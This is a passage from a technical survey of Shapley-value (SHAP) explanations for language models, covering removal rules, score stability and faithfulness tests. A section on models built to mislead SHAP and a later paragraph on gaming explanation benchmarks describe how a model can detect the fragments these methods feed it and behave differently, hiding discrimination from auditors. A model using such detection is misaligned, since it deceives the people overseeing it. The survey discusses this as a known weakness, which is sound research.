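A fixed mask token is the first formula with only one possible replacement. Deletion and blocked attention fit neither formula because they put nothing in the token's place. (The names vary. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call the first version "marginal", and Jumelet and Zuidema call the second "observational".)

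In practice, the conditional version needs a language model to propose the replacements. *Double Trouble* (2021), for example, takes BERT's ten most likely words for a gap and weights the resulting outputs by their probabilities. But the most likely word is often the one just removed. Suppose a sentiment model gives "an utter waste of time" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and 0.30 with any other word in place of "waste". A random replacement is almost never "waste", so removing the word lowers the probability by about 0.65. A good language model might restore "waste" 90% of the time. The average output is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, a drop of only 0.065. This is a tenth of the drop with random replacement, even though the sentiment model depends on the word just as much in both cases.

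Conditional values can also give credit to a word that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains "Angeles" and 0 otherwise, and "Los" is always followed by "Angeles" in the background texts, few of which mention the city. For the text "Los Angeles", the interventional Shapley values are essentially 0 for "Los" and 1 for "Angeles". With conditional replacements, "Los" alone is worth 1 because the missing word is always filled in as "Angeles", so each word gets about ½. The null-player axiom still holds because "Los" changes the value function, even though it never changes the model's output.

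Janzing and colleagues, as summarised by Jumelet and Zuidema, favour the interventional version on causal grounds. Removing a feature is an intervention, they argue, and should break the link between that feature and the others, so conditioning on the others is a mistake. Enouen and Liu prefer the conditional version because they think fixed and interventional replacements overemphasise the algebra of the model and neglect the statistics of the data. A model in normal use will hardly ever see "Los Tuesday", so its output on that phrase may seem irrelevant.

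The interventional version, or a fixed marker, is better for finding which tokens an output depended on, because a method for that purpose shouldn't assign importance to a word the model never used. The conditional version is better for measuring how much information a word adds to its context. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence never are. They also cite a theorem by Janzing and colleagues that, for perfectly correlated features, the two Shapley values can differ by an arbitrary factor.

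Mihaila and colleagues try to keep the text fluent without restoring the missing word by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps and leave all other words unchanged. Half of the fill-ins are meant to preserve the predicted label and half to change it. When asked to change the label, language models tended to replace "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great", so the prompt forbids synonyms for important words. This avoids the problem with "waste", but the replacements are chosen for their effect on the label and are no longer typical of the context, so the scores partly reflect how the prompt was written.

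Mihaila and colleagues computed the resulting scores with LIME. On all three of their datasets, these scores agreed more closely than SHAP's with the words that human annotators had marked. On film reviews, a marked word outranked an unmarked one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This agreement with annotators is evidence that the scores are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

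### Does the choice matter in practice?

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that both random and conditional replacements distort the scores because the replacements carry meaning of their own. In one example, BERT classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu's reference ranking places "plot" as the second most important word for that result. When a language model replaces only "confusing", giving "plot is fun but brief", BERT's probability for the negative class is 0.03. When it also replaces "plot", giving "practice is fun but brief", the probability rises to 0.51. In this comparison, "plot" appears to lower the probability by 0.48, but only because "practice" raises it.

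Ideally, a replacement $x'_i$ would say nothing about the label. Lu measures how close it comes by the normalised entropy of the model's predictions over the *L* possible labels:

$$\hat H(x'_i) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid x'_i)\,\log_2 p(y_j \mid x'_i)$$

This is 1 if the replacement leaves all labels equally likely and 0 if it settles the matter. Lu then multiplies the output for the text with the replacement by this weight, so the marginal contribution of token *i* becomes

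$$f(\text{text with } x_i) - \hat H(x'_i)\, f(\text{text with } x'_i)$$

Because the weight applies only to the second term, a token that makes no difference can still get a nonzero contribution. For example, if both outputs are 0.9 and the weight is 0.5, the token's contribution is 0.45. The scores then violate the null-player axiom and need not add up to the whole effect, so they are no longer Shapley values.

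They did do better in Lu's tests, which used BERT and RoBERTa on five datasets covering sentiment, inference, intent and topic. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT on three of those datasets. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted label's probability when padding tokens replace the 20% of words with the highest scores, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Random | Conditional | Random, reweighted | Conditional, reweighted |
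|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| SNIPS (user requests) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 20Newsgroup (topics) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Reweighting improved every result by 0.07 to 0.23. Changing only the removal rule made less difference, at most 0.06 between the two unweighted columns, and neither rule was always better. So most of the improvement comes from reweighting, and the study is weaker evidence for the importance of the removal rule than its argument suggests.

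Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) introduce *SyntaxShap*, a variant of SHAP that builds coalitions from a sentence's grammatical structure. They report that the removal rule made little difference, which appears to contradict Lu. But they computed the explanations with blocked attention and varied the rule only in their faithfulness test. In that test, they kept the top-scored words and removed the rest either by blocking attention or by inserting random tokens. The two rules gave nearly the same results with Mistral 7B. With GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, random tokens gave slightly worse results, but the methods' relative performance stayed the same.

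The two studies are compatible because Lu varied the rule that produces the scores, whereas Amara and colleagues varied the rule that tests them. They agree where they overlap, since Lu also ran the tests with deletion instead of padding and got similar results. Neither finding shows that a given token keeps its score when the rule changes, because averages over hundreds of sentences can stay the same while individual scores rise or fall.

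The model may matter too. The differences between rules nearly vanished when Hase and colleagues trained their models on incomplete text, and a large model trained on many fragments of online text might be similarly robust. That would fit the results for Mistral 7B and GPT-2, but none of these studies tested it.

### Models built to mislead SHAP

Because SHAP relies on unusual inputs, a developer can deliberately make its explanations misleading. Sarpong and Commey describe a 2020 result by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real data yet look fair under LIME and KernelSHAP. The model does this by detecting the altered inputs that these methods generate and responding to them differently.

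A program that screens job applications might reject any that mention a certain college. If its developer adds a detector that sends incomplete text to a second, harmless model, SHAP will mostly measure that model, because it runs the program once on the complete application and thousands of times on fragments. The rejection appears only when the last token is added. Every token is last equally often, so exact Shapley values divide the effect of the discrimination evenly among all tokens. In a 20-token application, the college's name and the word "the" would each get one-twentieth of the effect.

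Slack and colleagues worked with tabular data. Among later papers, *SHLIME* (2025) looks for defences against attacks on SHAP and LIME. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) rewords texts to change their LIME explanations, without changing the model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates explanations for models that combine images and text, and describes the security of such explanations as largely underexplored. None of the three builds a language model that hides its behaviour from SHAP. Building one should be easy in principle, since a model could readily detect a mask token or a missing verb. Replacing the removed word with a fluent alternative would make detection harder, but it can also hide that word's effect.

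### What to report

In their checklist for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey ask for the value function, the reference text or distribution, and, for sampled scores, the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance. For a language model, users should therefore report the exact token or text that replaces a removed one, and whether later tokens keep their positions. They should also list the parts of the prompt that are never removed, such as the instructions, and give the model's output when everything else is removed, because the scores are relative to that output. If a language model wrote the replacements, users should name it, give the number of replacements per coalition and report how often it restored the original word.

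Computing a second set of scores with a different removal rule is worth the extra model runs. If "waste" is the top word both when tokens are deleted and when they are replaced with padding tokens, the choice of rule hardly matters for identifying the top word. If the sign of its score changes, the user should report both scores and state what each one compares the word with. For example, "waste" might make a negative rating more likely than a padding token does, but less likely than no word at all.

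## How stable are the scores?

A token's score can differ between two computations even when the removal rule is the same. The program may have sampled different coalitions, the model may have generated different answers, a user may have reworded the prompt, or a developer may have retrained the model. Differences caused by sampling coalitions are always errors. After rewording or retraining, the model may depend on other words, and the scores should then differ. When the model generates different answers at random, whether the difference in scores is an error depends on what the user wants to explain.

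### Sampled coalitions

For a fixed model, prompt and value function, the Shapley values are fixed numbers, so if two estimates differ, at least one is wrong. In the "not good" example, "good" contributes −0.4 when "not" comes first and +0.8 when "good" comes first, for an average of 0.2. An estimate from ten randomly sampled orders would have the wrong sign about one time in six, because that is how often "not" comes first in at least seven of them.

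The usual remedy is to report an interval with each score. For permutation sampling, *SHAP@k* (2023) describes a 95% interval of the form

$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T_i}}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of sampled contributions for token *i* and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. For "good" the standard deviation is 0.6, so ten orders give a margin of 0.37 and a hundred give 0.12. It takes 35 orders before the margin is smaller than the score itself.

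KernelSHAP produces all the scores with one regression, so it has no separate list of contributions for each token. *Improving KernelSHAP* suggests computing several independent estimates from smaller batches of coalitions and using their spread. It also suggests sampling until the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule is strict; in "not good", where the gap is 1.0, permutation sampling would need 3,600 orders to meet it. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes an alternative, the bootstrap, which refits the regression many times on random selections from the coalitions already evaluated, so it needs no further model runs. In an example in *Shapley Values* (2025), a theoretical formula for KernelSHAP's error matched the actual spread over repeated estimates with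 as few as 256 samples.

If the removal rule draws random replacements, they add a second sampling error. *The Explanation Game* (2019) derives an interval that covers both.

Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate. The partition method draws no random coalitions, so it gives the same scores every time, but any error from its run limit also repeats exactly. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) found KernelSHAP noticeably more variable than integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients of the output along a path from a baseline to the real input. Integrated gradients does not sample coalitions, so we should expect it to be steadier whether or not it is more faithful. The comparison is also qualitative, and some of KernelSHAP's variation came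 from changes to the input and the background data.

### Random answers

If the value function is the log-probability of a fixed answer, repeated runs on the same input give practically the same number. If the value function compares written answers, the result can vary between runs, because programs usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often they pick unlikely tokens.

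Naudot and colleagues analyse how this affects Shapley values. Suppose the sentiment model's score for "not" alone averages −0.2 but varies from call to call, while the other three values stay fixed. The calculation uses this score twice, once as the value after "not" is added first and once as the starting point for adding "good" second. If the program calls the model separately for each use, it might get −0.1 the first time and −0.3 the second.

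| Score for "not" alone | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average, −0.2 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Fresh calls, −0.1 and then −0.3 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| One stored call, −0.1 | −0.75 | +0.15 | −0.60 |
| One stored call, −0.3 | −0.85 | +0.25 | −0.60 |

With fresh calls, the scores add up to −0.5 instead of −0.6. In the usual proof of efficiency, the value of every coalition between the empty and the full prompt appears with both a plus and a minus sign, so it cancels. When the two values come from separate calls to the model, they generally differ and don't cancel. The discrepancies average out to zero over many repetitions, so the sum is right in expectation, but Naudot and colleagues prove that no single computation can guarantee the correct sum. Averaging several answers each time a coalition's value is used shrinks the discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

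Caching does remove it, because the program stores the first result for each coalition and reuses that result wherever the coalition appears. The last two rows of the table both add up to −0.6, yet the scores in both are wrong, and neither row shows any sign of the error. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use.

They also prove that cached scores satisfy the null-player axiom, but the proof applies only to the stored numbers. If the model ignores a word, its answers with and without that word will still differ by chance, so the word will get a nonzero score. Storing the average of several answers for each coalition reduces this noise. The sum of the scores is then exact, and the spread of the answers gives an uncertainty interval. This takes several times as many calls.

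Naudot and colleagues compared the variants by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asking for the most likely disease, at a temperature of 0.2. Each symptom received a score, and a separate model turned each answer and the original answer into vectors to compare them. With ten symptoms, caching reduces the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. As the lists grew longer, the cached scores kept the steadiest similarity to the uncached ones, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated notably.

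This evidence is thin. The study treats the uncached scores as the gold standard, although they are noisy themselves, and doesn't report how well they agree with a second uncached run. It covers only one model and one type of prompt, at a low temperature, and presents the similarities only as graphs.

The value function can magnify small random differences in wording. *MaxShapley* describes two answers that mean the same to a human reader but received average ratings of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs from a language model judge. The judge's ratings of identical text hardly varied. A chance difference in wording can therefore look like a large effect of removing a source.

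Chen and Guo measured how much the final ranking varies. They had GPT-5.2 rate the risk described in a company's annual report on a scale from 0 to 10, and computed Shapley values for the report's risk sections 30 times. The table shows the results for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the last before the bank collapsed. The right-hand column gives the average distance between a section's rank in a single run and its rank by average score.

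| Section | Average score | 95% interval | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92 to 4.15 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65 to 2.85 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Legal and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Strategic and reputational | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0 |

The top two sections kept their ranks in every run. Chen and Guo call the fluctuations among sections with similar scores acceptable, but the middle three shifted about as much as they would have if each run had ordered them at random. The expected shifts would then be 1, 0.67 and 1, almost exactly those in the table. If a user ran the program once and operational risk ranked third, that rank would be due to chance.

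The intervals apply to averages over 30 runs. The interval for credit risk implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Averaging is legitimate because Shapley values are linear, so the average of the scores is the Shapley value of the average output. The players here are whole sections of a report, and single tokens with smaller effects would be harder to rank.

Whether the variation counts as an error depends on the question. It is noise for someone who wants to know how the model usually responds, and more runs reduce it. Someone investigating one answer the model has already given can avoid it by using the log-probability of that answer, if the provider makes it available.

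### Reworded prompts

When a user rewords a prompt and the scores change, the output alone can't show whether the model now relies on different words. Chen and Guo replaced "strong" with "stable" in the sentence about quarterly earnings, and FinBERT's sentiment score fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.87. But the attribution of the replaced word fell from 0.95 to 0.57, and that of "earnings", which they had not changed, rose from 0.05 to 0.34. Their program evaluated every coalition, so sampling error did not cause these shifts. For FinBERT, "strong" is positive almost regardless of what follows, but "stable" is vague without "earnings" beside it. The attributions correctly reflect this difference, even though the output changed little.

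In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), Sakib, Wang and colleagues studied rewording on a larger scale. They computed SHAP scores for film reviews with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), then replaced words with synonyms at a rate of 20% and recomputed the scores. On test reviews from SST-2, their stability measure fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021). For RoBERTa it fell from 0.200 to 0.179.

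These figures are average cosine similarities between the SHAP scores of different reviews with the same label. They don't show how much paraphrasing a text changes its scores, because no review is compared with its own paraphrase. Different reviews share few words, so even a perfect method would give low similarities. DistilBERT's similarities were all below 0.02, which leaves little to interpret.

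Sampling error is another problem, and Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes it. They allowed KernelSHAP 100 evaluations per text, but some texts may have had up to 512 tokens. For texts that long, KernelSHAP's regression would have fewer observations than unknowns, so it could not determine every score.

A direct test would measure the difference in score between each word and its replacement, and compare it with the difference between two computations on the unchanged text. It should also check whether the rewording changed the model's behavior, which is hard to tell when its answers vary even for the same text. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a way to check this using only the text of the answers.

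Their program collects *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the reworded one. It measures how similar in meaning the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the new answers. The distance between these two sets of similarities is the effect size. The program then shuffles all 2*k* answers, splits them into two random groups and repeats the calculation, say 999 times. If the rewording made no difference, the distance for the real split should be similar to those for the random splits. If only 12 of the 999 random splits produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013. The shuffling reuses the same answers, so it requires no extra calls to the model.

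A high p-value means only that the test found no difference in meaning, as measured by the similarity function. The model may still treat the two prompts differently, and a small *k* makes a real difference easy to miss.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), by the same three researchers, applies this approach to each token of a prompt. The result is close to a leave-one-out score with a significance test. Like leave-one-out, it should miss the importance of two tokens when either one is enough to produce the answer. Testing many tokens also produces false positives. If 100 tokens have no effect, about five will appear to matter at a 5% threshold, so the user has to correct for the number of tests.

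### Retrained models

Retraining produces a different model, so the scores can change and still be just as correct for the new model as the old scores were for the old one. Most studies of retraining fine-tune a model (train an existing one further on a particular task) and change only the random seed between runs. The seed determines things like the order of the training texts.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, used about 42,000 exam questions to fine-tune and test DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. The model predicted differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question favours male or female students of equal ability. One version predicted the size of the difference, and a second predicted the probabilities of three categories. They trained each version twice. Both copies of the first version explained 33% of the variance in the test set, and both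 copies of the second explained 31%. Yet the tokens' SHAP scores correlated at only 0.66 between the two copies of the first version and 0.60 between the two copies of the second.

Maeda and Lu used the partition method, so random sampling of coalitions can't explain this. The copies probably made similar predictions, since averaging their predictions barely improved accuracy. Most likely, they relied on partly different words to reach those predictions, which is easier when the text only weakly predicts the result, as it does here.

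Averaging the scores from two retrained copies of the model raised their estimated reliability to 0.80 and 0.75, and increased their correlation with the actual differences between male and female students by about a tenth. Averaging suits Maeda and Lu because they want to learn about exam questions. But someone auditing a single deployed model needs that model's scores, and an average over several retrained copies may not describe any one of them.

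How much the seed matters depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per task, selected 100 whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all of them labelled alike. They used layer-wise relevance propagation rather than SHAP. This method passes the output backwards through the network's layers to divide it among the tokens, and involves no random sampling. They measured stability as the correlation between one model's explanation and the average explanation of the others.

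When the models had to distinguish ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James", the correlation was nearly perfect. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every test sentence correctly, but the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. No token in the text could be credited for the missing word. The 0.7 figure doesn't apply to SHAP, but any method that scores only the words present has the same problem.

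Loncour and colleagues found a similar contrast in real texts. Explanations were more stable for models that distinguished astrophysics from number theory abstracts than for models that distinguished news reports from opinion pieces. They suggest this is because the two scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, though the abstracts also differed from the news and opinion pieces in length and language.

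### A theorem about correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some instability across retrained models is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance to a model, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP score across a dataset. It involves three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts feature *j* above feature *k* whenever *j* is more important in the model at hand.
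- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features *j* and *k* in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which *j* is more important and another in which *k* is. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say *j*. A stable ranking must then put *j* first for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model must put *k* first, which is a contradiction. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

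The proof is short, so the result depends mostly on its premise. Caraker and colleagues show that the premise holds when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favor either one. Swapping the two features in a trained model then gives an equally accurate model with their importances exchanged. Correlation alone is not enough. In a set of Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but the importances within each pair differed so much that their order remained stable.

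The solution is to give up completeness by averaging the importances over many trained models and reporting a tie when the average can't separate two features. Instability across models doesn't make SHAP wrong about any particular model, and people who use one fixed model don't need a ranking that also fits models trained with other seeds.

Retraining a model can change the order of SHAP scores far more than sampling error does. Caraker and colleagues used a dataset of breast tumour measurements and called a pair of features unstable if their order flipped more than 10% of the time. When they recomputed KernelSHAP 20 times for one neural network with different background samples, 11% of the pairs were unstable. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. Some of that difference may come from the test data, which also changed with the random seed.

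Neighbouring words carry overlapping information too, so Caraker and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DistilBERT. They ranked the tokens in ten sentences by the average attention weight each token receives across all layers and heads. Among five copies fine-tuned with different seeds, 14.5% of adjacent token pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". The figure was the same after longer training.

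With only five copies, a single copy that disagrees makes a pair unstable. The rankings of whole sentences were mostly stable, with an average correlation of 0.96. When Caraker and colleagues instead added random noise to the parameters of the attention heads, the share of unstable pairs rose to 88%. But the noise was about 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary retraining.

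The paper presents the DistilBERT results as preliminary evidence, not as an extension of the theorem to transformers. Attention weights are not SHAP values, and groups of correlated features have no clear counterpart among token positions, so a theorem about attention would need different definitions and axioms.

### Do the scores change when they should?

One test of SHAP replaces a model's weights with random numbers and checks whether the scores change. They should change almost automatically, because exact scores must add up to the new model's total effect. Passing would therefore prove little, since a program that assigned scores at random would also pass. Failing would be more informative, because if a randomised model produced much the same heat map as the trained one, the pattern would probably come from the removal rule rather than anything the model had learned. None of the retraining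 studies ran this test on SHAP.

Changing a decisive word is a more demanding test because it can show whether the scores move in the right direction. Chen and Guo prove that if one word gives a higher output than another in every context, its Shapley value is at least as high. The lower score for "stable" than for "strong" is consistent with this. However, the theorem does not apply if the order reverses in some contexts. For example, "strong" may give a higher sentiment score than "weak" in most sentences but a lower one after "not".

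Maeda and Lu tested the size of the scores as well as their direction. They replaced the highest- or lowest-scoring token in each exam question with an unknown-word marker, then compared the token's score with the change in the prediction. For tokens that favoured female students, the correlation was 0.95 in the model that predicted categories and 0.90 in the model that predicted a number. For tokens that favoured male students, the magnitude of the correlation was 0.71 and 0.28, respectively.

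Some mismatch is normal, because replacing one token gives something closer to a leave-one-out score than a SHAP score. But a correlation of 0.28 means those tokens' scores were a poor guide to how much the prediction would change without them.

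## How is faithfulness tested?

Maeda and Lu replaced one token at a time and compared each token's score with the change in the prediction. Most faithfulness tests instead use a group of top-scored tokens. If the scores are faithful, removing the group should change the output a lot, and keeping only the group should hardly change it.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Let $R_k$ be the *k* tokens with the highest scores, and let the value function *v* return the model's probability for its original answer. Then

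$$\text{comp}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus R_k) \qquad\qquad \text{suff}_k = v(N) - v(R_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the top *k* tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. No single *k* is right, so testers usually average over several. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, used the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. They chose these two measures because an earlier comparison with four others found that they favour more faithful explanations.

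A deletion curve shows the probability as the program removes the tokens one by one, starting with the highest score. With a good ranking the curve falls quickly, which leaves a small area under it:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{v(N \setminus R_{k-1}) + v(N \setminus R_k)}{2}$$

An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order, so there a large area is good.

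The email filter from earlier outputs 1 if a text contains "refund" and at least one of "late" and "broken". Shapley values rank "refund" first, with "late" and "broken" tied for second. The table breaks the tie in favour of "late" and compares the resulting ranking with one that puts "refund" last.

| | "refund", "late", "broken" | "late", "broken", "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top 1 | 1 | 0 |
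| Comprehensiveness, top 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency, top 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, top 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (lower is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The Shapley ranking does better on all three tests. Its average sufficiency of 0.5 is the best any ranking can achieve here, because no single word triggers this filter. For a filter triggered by "refund" alone, the best possible value would be 0.

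*Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes the general point that the highest and lowest scores any explanation can reach depend on the model, so raw scores from different models are not comparable. It proposes a normalised version, which takes much more computation. The problem affects the study by Tropeano and colleagues, who removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and scored the faithfulness of KernelSHAP and LIME after each removal. The scores often got worse, sometimes while accuracy held steady. But removing layers changes the model, and with it the range of possible scores, so a worse raw score does not necessarily mean a less faithful explanation.

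These tests also use only the ranking of the tokens by score. Scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 get the same result as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, although only one of those sets can be the Shapley values. Comparing the sum of the scores with the whole effect could check their sizes, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods such as SHAP pass this check trivially because their scores add up by design.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses coarser versions of both measures that record only whether the predicted label changes. It also perturbs the same number of tokens for every method. This keeps the comparison fair when some explanations mark single words and others mark phrases, since removing more text usually changes more labels.

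### Grading removal by removal

These tests remove tokens and record the output, which is also how SHAP computes the scores being tested. Both $v(N \setminus R_k)$ and $v(R_k)$ are values of coalitions, the same kind of number that goes into a Shapley value. If the tester uses the same removal rule as SHAP, the test mostly measures how well a ranking summarises the outputs it was computed from. It can detect sampling error or a ranking that handles interactions poorly, but not a removal rule that produces misleading outputs, because the scores and the test both depend on those outputs.

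When only the top token is removed (*k* = 1), the test is completely circular. Comprehensiveness is then that token's leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out on it.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement determines which method scores best, even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the tester replaces a feature with zero, the output changes by $w_i x_i$, and methods that rank features by that product do best. For this model, the product is also the feature's Shapley value relative to an all-zero input. If the tester instead adds random noise to the feature, the output changes by $w_i$ times the noise, and methods that rank features by the gradient $w_i$ do best. Both kinds of method describe the model correctly. On a real image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 methods on the deletion test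 also changed with the replacement.

Insertion curves ranked the methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still mostly filler. A method could therefore do well by quickly making the picture look normal again. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that the choice of replacement had a milder effect on deletion. The same two methods ranked highest under every replacement, and only their order changed.

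*Double Trouble* documented the bias for text in 2021. An earlier paper had proposed a leave-one-out score that uses BERT to fill the gap with likely words, and had reported that it beat scores using cruder replacements, but its test also used BERT to fill gaps. *Double Trouble* repeated the comparison and added a second version of the test that simply deletes words. The table shows the area under the curve as the first 20% of tokens are removed, for two BERT classifiers. Lower is better.

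| Task | How the method removes a word | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT fill-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | BERT fill-in | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | BERT fill-in | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | Deletion | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Of four methods, the one that used BERT fill-ins came last on both tasks when the test deleted words and first on both when the test used fill-ins. The method that deleted words did best when the test also deleted them. *Double Trouble* notes that this bias toward methods that match the test should in principle also affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and averaging over coalitions does not protect SHAP from it. But Amara and colleagues and Lu each changed the removal rule in their tests and saw little difference in how the methods compared.

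One way to avoid this problem is to retrain the classifier. The tester removes the top-scored words from every training text, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. *Double Trouble* did this for the film reviews, where the original classifiers were right 92.6% of the time. Removing the top 10% of words reduced accuracy to 74.6% for plain deletion scores and 76.2% for the fill-in scores, compared with 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. At 20% and 30%, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. So both methods found words that matter, and the fill-in method's apparent advantage had come from the earlier test.

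Retraining makes incomplete texts familiar, but it tests a new model instead of the one being explained. It can also reward a method for the pattern of gaps it leaves, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows can reveal the class by itself. For example, a method might keep only the first word of every positive review and only the last word of every negative one. If the gaps stay visible, a retrained classifier could label every review correctly from the position of the remaining word, whatever that word is.

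Developers can game the tests without retraining on explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, dramatically raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency while leaving a model's predictions and explanations on ordinary texts unchanged. They exploited the fact that excerpts, leftovers and full texts look different, so a model can treat each kind differently. Slack and colleagues used a similar trick against SHAP itself. A good score may therefore reflect how the model handles fragments rather than the quality of the explanation.

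### Explanations that leak the label

SHAP scores words for one label at a time, and words that count against that label get negative scores. An excerpt made of the highest-scoring words therefore leaves out the evidence against the label.

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) give a hypothetical hospital example. A discharge summary contains the note "pt denies chest pain", and the patient's chance of readmission given the whole summary is 55%. "Denies" lowers that chance, so it gets a negative score and is left out of the excerpt. The excerpt then mentions chest pain without the denial, and the chance appears to be 80%.

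The sufficiency score for this excerpt is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, which is better than the 0 an excerpt would get if it preserved the prediction exactly. Tropeano and colleagues interpret negative values in the usual way, as evidence that the top words are sufficient. But a doctor who read only the highlighted words would be far too confident. Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores would probably have kept "denies" here.

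Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. They prove that if a method uses the correct label to choose its words, the excerpts can predict that label better on average than the full texts do, which is impossible for a method that doesn't use the correct label. They also prove that SHAP scores for the model's own predicted label, which don't use the correct label, can still make the predicted label of a particular text look more likely than it is.

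Their alternative, SHAP-KL, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, so that a coalition is worth more the closer it keeps every label's probability to its original value. "Denies" would then get credit for holding the probability of readmission down to 55%.

### Soft tests on Llama and Mistral

Soft tests avoid a fixed cut-off between top tokens and the rest. They treat each score $s_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. A token with a score of 0.9 nearly always stays, and one with 0.1 usually has its vector replaced by zeros. (Each random sample still wipes out whole tokens, so the model still receives unnatural inputs.)

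The tester measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Write Δ for that distance when tokens stay with probability $s_i$, Δ′ when they stay with probability $1 - s_i$, and Δ₀ when every vector is zero. Then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0} \qquad\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta'}{\Delta_0}$$

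Higher values are better on both measures. If the all-zero prompt changes the output by 0.8 and the partly kept prompt changes it by 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected share of tokens kept equals the average score, so a method with larger scores keeps more of the text and preserves more of the output, even if it gives the wrong tokens high scores. On long film reviews, attention weights kept about 17 words and random scores kept about 80, so random scores did better on soft sufficiency (0.132 versus 0.052). Larger scores also help on soft comprehensiveness, because in that test they remove more of the text.

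Their correction fixes the share of tokens to keep, π, and raises every score to a power α chosen so that the average matches it:

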